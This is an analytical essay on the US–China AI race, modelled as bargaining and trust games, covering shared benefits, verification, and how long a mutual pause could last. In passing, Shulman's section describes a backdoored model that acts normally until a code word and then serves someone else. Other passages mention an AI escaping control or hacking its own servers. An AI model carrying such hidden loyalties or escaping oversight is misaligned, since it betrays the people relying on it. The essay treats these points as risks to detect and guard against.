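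Calls for restraint are especially hard to interpret when they come from the country that is behind. China would gain from an American slowdown whether it feared AI or simply wanted time to catch up, and Trump assumes it wants to catch up. Beijing could make its fear more believable by delaying a Chinese company's model on safety grounds, because a country that only wanted to catch up would not hold back its own companies. Washington could make its own concern about AI more believable by letting outsiders check how fast American companies are moving. Of the restraint reported so far on either side, the slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic involved the greatest sacrifice, and no government ordered it.

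## When states gain more by sharing the prize than by racing for it

A larger prize can be a reason to share it, although people who argue for racing usually treat it as a stronger reason to fight. If AI adds enough output, half of the gain would make a country far richer than it is today, and it could lose everything by fighting for the other half.

### A certain half or an even chance

Suppose AI will produce ten units of output for two countries to divide. They can agree to take five each, or they can race, which gives each an even chance of getting nine units or one. Racing also yields each country five units on average, so a government that cared only about the average would have no preference.

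Most people don't value wealth this way, because an extra $10,000 changes a poor family's life more than a rich one's. Economists often assume instead that every doubling is worth the same, so that going from one unit to two is as good as going from four to eight. For a country with these preferences, an even chance of two outcomes is worth the square root of their product:

√(9 × 1) = 3

Each country values the race only as much as receiving three units for certain, so both would rather accept any split between 3–7 and 7–3 than race.

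A risk of catastrophe lowers the value of racing further. If the race also has a 10 percent chance of leaving each country with a tenth of a unit, it is worth only 2.1 units. But the method doesn't work for extinction. Output would have to halve infinitely many times to reach zero, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would outweigh any gain, and no government behaves as if that were true.

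A country's odds of winning also affect whether it will share. A country with an 80 percent chance of getting the nine units values the race at 5.8 units, before accounting for any risk of catastrophe. It would reject an equal split but accept six units. A country prefers racing to an equal split once it thinks its chance of winning is above 73 percent.

### The argument from abundance

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) that AI could make resources so plentiful that rivals would have much less reason to fight over them. He calls a future "Paretotopian" if a wide range of people would strongly prefer it to the present and almost nobody would be worse off. The table applies his argument to two countries that have five units each today.

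| Total output | A country with half gets | A country with 90% gets | A country with 10% gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units (50% more than today) | 7.5 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 units (1,000 times today's) | 5,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

If the combined output of two equally rich countries grows by half and one takes 90 percent, the other is left with less than a third of what it has now, so it has good reason to fight. If output grows a thousandfold, the same 10 percent share makes that country 200 times richer than it is today. In an earlier talk at EA Global, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), Drexler concluded that what matters after such an expansion is "some reasonable division of gains".

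This conclusion doesn't follow from the assumption about doublings. Going from half of the total to 90 percent is worth 0.85 of a doubling whether the total is 15 units or 10,000. Drexler concedes this in a footnote but answers that people judge outcomes from their current position. For example, someone living on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that income than about receiving $200 million a year instead of $100 million. That is plausible, but it requires governments to decide on the whole expansion at once. In practice they decide model by model and year by year, and after each step they may judge the next one from their new position.

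The argument is stronger when racing is dangerous. Suppose racing would get a country 90 percent unless it caused a catastrophe that left the country with a thousandth of what it has today. The country should accept up to a 7.4 percent risk of catastrophe if total output will grow by half, but only up to 4.1 percent if output will grow a thousandfold. It has much more to lose in the richer world, while the extra share is still worth only 0.85 of a doubling.

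Drexler's reasoning already has some force in the explosive scenario, although none of the scenarios for the next ten years comes close to a thousandfold expansion. A country that produces $30 trillion today would produce $129 trillion if it led by seven months and $113 trillion if it came second. The leader's output would double 2.1 times and the runner-up's 1.9 times. Measured in doublings, second place therefore gives about nine-tenths of the benefit of first, even though the present value of the prize is in the tens of trillions of dollars.

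Drexler admits that abundance doesn't satisfy every desire. Status is relative, and he calls the wish for power over others "problematic". He also believes countries could remain secure next to a much richer rival if they built the right defences, but he leaves that question for later work. That omission is the most important gap in the argument, because a government that expects its rival to use new wealth for conquest won't be reassured by becoming rich itself.

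### Countries that want to be ahead

A government may care about the gap between itself and its rival more than about its own wealth. Catalini and colleagues describe such a government with a short formula, in which ψ is the weight it puts on its rival's strength:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

If ψ is 1, an equal split of ten units is worth 5 − 5 = 0. An equal split of ten thousand units is also worth nothing, so abundance gives this government no reason to share. If ψ is 0.5, an equal split of ten units is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 to each country, and an equal split of ten thousand is worth 2,500. A larger total therefore helps both countries unless they care about each other's strength at least as much as their own.

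Catalini and colleagues conclude that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides cut safety to the minimum, because a country that slows down for safety loses ground if the other continues. But their formula leaves out catastrophe. They reason that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one. If a government gave real weight to both dangers, the formula would need another term, and a large enough shared danger could turn the game into a trust game.

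The formula also gives some reason for hope, because a government that cares only about its relative position (ψ = 1) loses nothing from a pause that both sides keep. Suppose the leader has a capability of 100 and its rival 90. If both add 50 in a year, the leader is ahead by ten, just as it would be if both had stood still. Such a government has no reason to want a share of the benefits, but it also has no reason to object to equal restraint, provided it can be sure that the restraint is equal.

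Few governments count every gain by a rival as an equal loss for themselves. If Washington did, its chip sales to China would make little sense. Governments probably give a rival's gains much more weight in military matters.

### Why rivals fail to agree on a deal that both prefer

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the puzzle that countries go to war even though, because war is costly, there should nearly always be a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer. Suppose two countries dispute land worth ten units, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them one unit. Fighting is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to each, so both do better with any division that gives each of them between four and six. In an AI race, the room for a deal comes from the danger of catastrophe and whatever the countries spend only to stay ahead of each other.

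Fearon argues that rational governments fail to reach such a deal when power is about to shift, when they hide information from each other, or when they can't divide what they want.

**Shifting power.** Suppose the two countries agree to split the land equally, but one will soon be strong enough to win a war nine times out of ten. War will then be worth eight units to it, so it will demand at least eight. Its rival can expect to keep at most two and would rather fight now, while fighting is still worth four. The rising country would promise to accept five, but nothing can hold it to that promise once it is stronger.

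In disputes over land, the balance of power usually takes years or decades to shift, unless the land itself would help its owner win the next war. In AI it could shift within months if automated research greatly sped up progress, so a deal is harder to reach than one over land. But if Fearon is right that AGI would give little power to coerce a country with nuclear weapons, the balance would shift much less and a deal would be easier.

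**Hidden information** can prevent a deal. If each country in the ten-unit example thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning the race, each demands at least 5.8 units, and no division can satisfy both. Governments have a reason to exaggerate their strength to get a better deal, so they can't simply tell each other the truth and be believed.

In a land dispute, both sides can see the territory and armies are hard to hide, although a government's willingness to fight is not visible. With AI, countries can see each other's data centres from space but not what the AI systems inside them can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already broken into its systems, so both sides could go to war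 expecting to win. Even the public evidence leaves much room for disagreement, since Trump's estimate of the American lead was about twice the measured one.

Land is often easier to share than it looks, though two governments can't both be sovereign over Taiwan. The United States got its bases in Greenland while the island stayed Danish, and Hensel and Mitchell found that states were more likely to settle claims peacefully when they cared about the land as homeland. Fearon also doubted that many disputes are indivisible, because one side can usually compensate the other with money or concessions elsewhere.

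The economic gains from AI are easier to divide than almost any territory, and so easier to bargain over, since countries can share profits, chips or access to models. But if AI lets its owner destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent, it's harder to bargain over than land, because countries can't share the ability to disarm each other.

### The case for dealing early

In the second part of his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman explained why a deal becomes harder once one side is ahead. He imagined a country behind in AI that is negotiating an agreement on safety standards and on sharing the proceeds. It can't judge whether the leader's AI is safe or gives honest advice. The leader could let the other country inspect the model, but won't want to hand over the source of its own bargaining power.

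Handing over the AI might not help much anyway. Shulman notes that even Russia's and China's security agencies can't find every hidden flaw in a product such as Windows. An AI model can be worse, because its makers could train it to behave normally until it receives a code word and then act for someone else. A country that accepted a rival's AI as its share of the benefits could be accepting a system that would spy on it or be used as a weapon against it. Shulman wants governments to invest in ways of detecting such hidden loyalties, which they need in any case for the systems they buy from their own contractors.

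His account implies that rivals should negotiate before either is far ahead. In the ten-unit example, both countries would accept an equal split while the odds are even, but a clear favourite would not. And if a government doesn't know whether it will win, the terms it negotiates for the loser could end up applying to it.

Shulman opposes voluntary pauses by AI companies now and worries that pausing too soon would use up the willingness to pause later. He sees a stronger case for binding international controls closer to the dangerous period, when having two years instead of two months to align a system that might hack its own servers could make an enormous difference. Governments could address both concerns by agreeing on terms early but slowing down only when AI reaches an agreed level of capability.

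### Is the race a trust game?

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want to race usually expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a system that escaped control could also defeat the country that built it. A decisive advantage also requires very rapid progress, since slow progress would let rivals keep up, and rapid progress leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the system would gain enormous power over their fellow citizens, so a country that won the race might not remain a democracy.

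If these dangers are large enough, each country prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained. *The Manhattan Trap* illustrates this with payoffs of 10 for each country if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if:

10 × chance that the rival holds back ≥ 2 × that chance + 1 × chance that the rival races

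This is true whenever the rival has at least an 11 percent chance of holding back. Even very poor verification (ways for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement) could therefore be enough. This is the paper's main reply to people who think a treaty would need near-perfect inspection.

The 11 percent depends entirely on the chosen payoffs. Under Roussel and colleagues' payoffs for two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, with a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe win is good, a country would need to be about 48 percent sure of its rival. In a tense year, a government might not have even that much confidence.

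*The Manhattan Trap* gives another example, in which a country races even though it fears the result. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it expects a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. If the United States cares most about survival, it will build. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent would reverse that decision, even if the United States remained just as distrustful and selfish.

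*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, reaches a similar conclusion based on three dangers: a rival may overtake the country that started the race, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of AI. According to the paper, China is not yet clearly racing towards superintelligence, but American talk of a race could provoke it to start.

Aschenbrenner replies to such arguments that a healthy lead makes caution possible, because the leader can spend some of its extra months on safety and then negotiate from strength. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues supports him on this point, since a leader far enough ahead in that model takes every precaution. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that his plan works only if China accepts American superintelligence without attacking first and the US government uses its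 lead for safety work. Trump refused to slow down even though he thought the US lead was large.

A more basic objection is that nobody can say what superintelligence would be like, so governments shouldn't base policy on it. Fearon has argued along these lines. The paper answers that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as disease-causing viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. The paper doesn't estimate how much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe, and whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game depends on that number. With RAND's payoffs and the prize in the large scenario, it becomes a trust game if racing adds just 0.07 percentage points to the risk.

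*The Manhattan Trap* also has little relevance for readers who expect AI to bring only modest military gains. Its three dangers follow from the assumption that AI would give a decisive advantage, and they shrink if the advantage is smaller. A smaller advantage would also give states less reason to race.

### Narrowing the gap between first and second

In all the models of the race, countries take fewer risks when second place is not much worse than first. A payment from the winner to the loser is an efficient way to narrow that gap, because each dollar makes the winner one dollar poorer and the loser one dollar richer, reducing the gap by two. In the large scenario, the prize for a seven-month lead was $2.8 trillion. If both countries agreed beforehand that the winner would pay the loser $700 billion, the prize would fall by half, to $1.4 trillion.

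Fearon's problem of shifting power arises here too. A winner with a decisive lead could cancel the payments, and a rival that expected this would not believe the promise to pay. Countries could instead swap some of the benefits in advance, for example by giving each other shares in their leading AI companies, so that the loser would already own part of the winner's profits. A government could still confiscate the shares, much as Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022, so this works better for a modest lead than for a decisive one.

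Safety research is easier to share than profits. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has an interest in giving away methods that prevent this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares such methods to the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States told the Soviet Union about these locks during the Cold War because it didn't want a Soviet weapon to go off by accident. But unlike a lock, which doesn't make a warhead more powerful, a technique that makes an AI more obedient may also make it more useful.

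### What inspectors would have to check

Sharing the prize reduces the temptation to race, but a country may still want to be first for military reasons. Common limits on AI development address that motive directly. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, is one of the more detailed proposals for such limits. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and large training runs take place only in audited clusters.

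Arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* borrows this explanation from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Arms control works best for weapons that inspectors can easily tell apart from civilian technology and that aren't mixed in with the rest of the economy. The paper claims that superintelligence projects meet both conditions, because they would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and countries could keep their military systems in other buildings.

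That claim looks weaker than it did in 2024. The most capable models are now products that companies sell to millions of customers. The same chips can train a new model or serve an old one, so an inspector who finds a huge data centre still has to find out what it is used for. By the paper's own account, control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is meant for accidents, so it wouldn't reveal secret training.

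### How long a pause can last

Inspectors can miss some violations as long as they find one in time for the other country to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time that is. In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader and gets 81 percent of its initial progress by copying. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it catches up and takes 12 months to close the gap.

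Both countries then agree to stop making their AI more capable while continuing safety research. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly continues gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, but if its rival catches it, both go back to racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile when:

3.2 − (3.2 − 1.0) × chance of being caught in time = 2.5

A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, so inspectors can miss most violations. But neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At the price Gan assumes, spending that much gives inspectors about a 5.4 percent chance of detecting cheating each month, so the cumulative chance reaches 32 percent after 6.9 months. Gan calls this period the critical window. If a cheating country could catch up faster, the agreement would no longer be worth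 its cost.

The time available shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has the same gap to close but more computing power. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The catch-up time falls below the critical window after 18.9 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

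| Change to the main example | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart after detecting a violation | month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | month 25.5 |

Sharing benefits also makes the agreement last longer. If the leader gave the follower 0.1 of its payoff of 2.5 for as long as both complied, the follower would be less tempted to cheat, and by the same method the agreement would hold until about month 22. A freeze on new chips would help even more. In Gan's model, the agreement weakens over time only because computing power grows, so it would stop weakening if neither country added any. AI companies would strongly resist a freeze, since they need new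 chips to serve their customers.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection for illustration, and in the model, overtaking the paused leader counts as winning something decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the final level of capability first. If only the final result matters, cheating would gain the follower little.

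Deterrence also offers less protection than it seems to. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Catching 90 percent of violations within the first 12-month window would require inspections about 3.5 times as intensive as those the countries are willing to pay for.

Gan's payoffs make the race a prisoner's dilemma, while *The Manhattan Trap* calls it a trust game, but a small change in one of Gan's assumptions would turn the first into the second. Gan assumes that a country racing alone has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chance were above 34 percent, even undetected cheating would yield less than the 2.5 a country gets from cooperating, and inspectors would only have to reassure each country that the other was cooperating.

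Greater danger doesn't always make an agreement safer, though. The threat that the other country will start racing again deters cheating only if it is believable. When Gan uses the catastrophe risks from the underlying takeoff scenario, racing from the start of the pause ends in disaster 80 percent of the time. A country that discovered cheating would then rather keep waiting than race, so no amount of inspection can deter a violation. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

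### Why equal rivals have less time

Gan finds that an agreement between equals is less stable than one between unequal states. In the table, the follower stays six months behind but relies less on copying and more on its own research.

| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from copying | Time to catch up at the start | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | month 18.9 |
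| 61% | 9.1 months | month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | month 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 months | never starts |
| None, and the follower has as many chips as the leader | 4.4 months | never starts |

A follower's copying slows down as it gets closer to the leader, but its own research doesn't, and that research speeds up as the follower adds chips. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the one in the main example. Halving the cost of inspection would make an agreement with such a follower possible, at least at the start.

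If the two countries are equally capable, a secret project puts the cheater ahead at once, so whether an agreement can hold depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, no agreement works at the assumed price, but if it takes 12 months, an agreement can hold for about a year.

The United States and China currently look more like the main example, because China is about seven months behind, learns a great deal from American models and has far fewer advanced chips. This gap gives both countries more time to respond to cheating than they would have as equals. That extra time will shrink if China succeeds in building its own chip industry.

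The effect of sharing therefore depends on what the leader shares. Sharing medicines or consumer goods gives the follower more to lose from breaking the agreement without helping it catch up faster. Sharing chips also gives the follower more to lose, but it can then catch up sooner. American export controls have the reverse effect, giving Washington more time to respond to a secret Chinese project but making Beijing more suspicious of any agreement.
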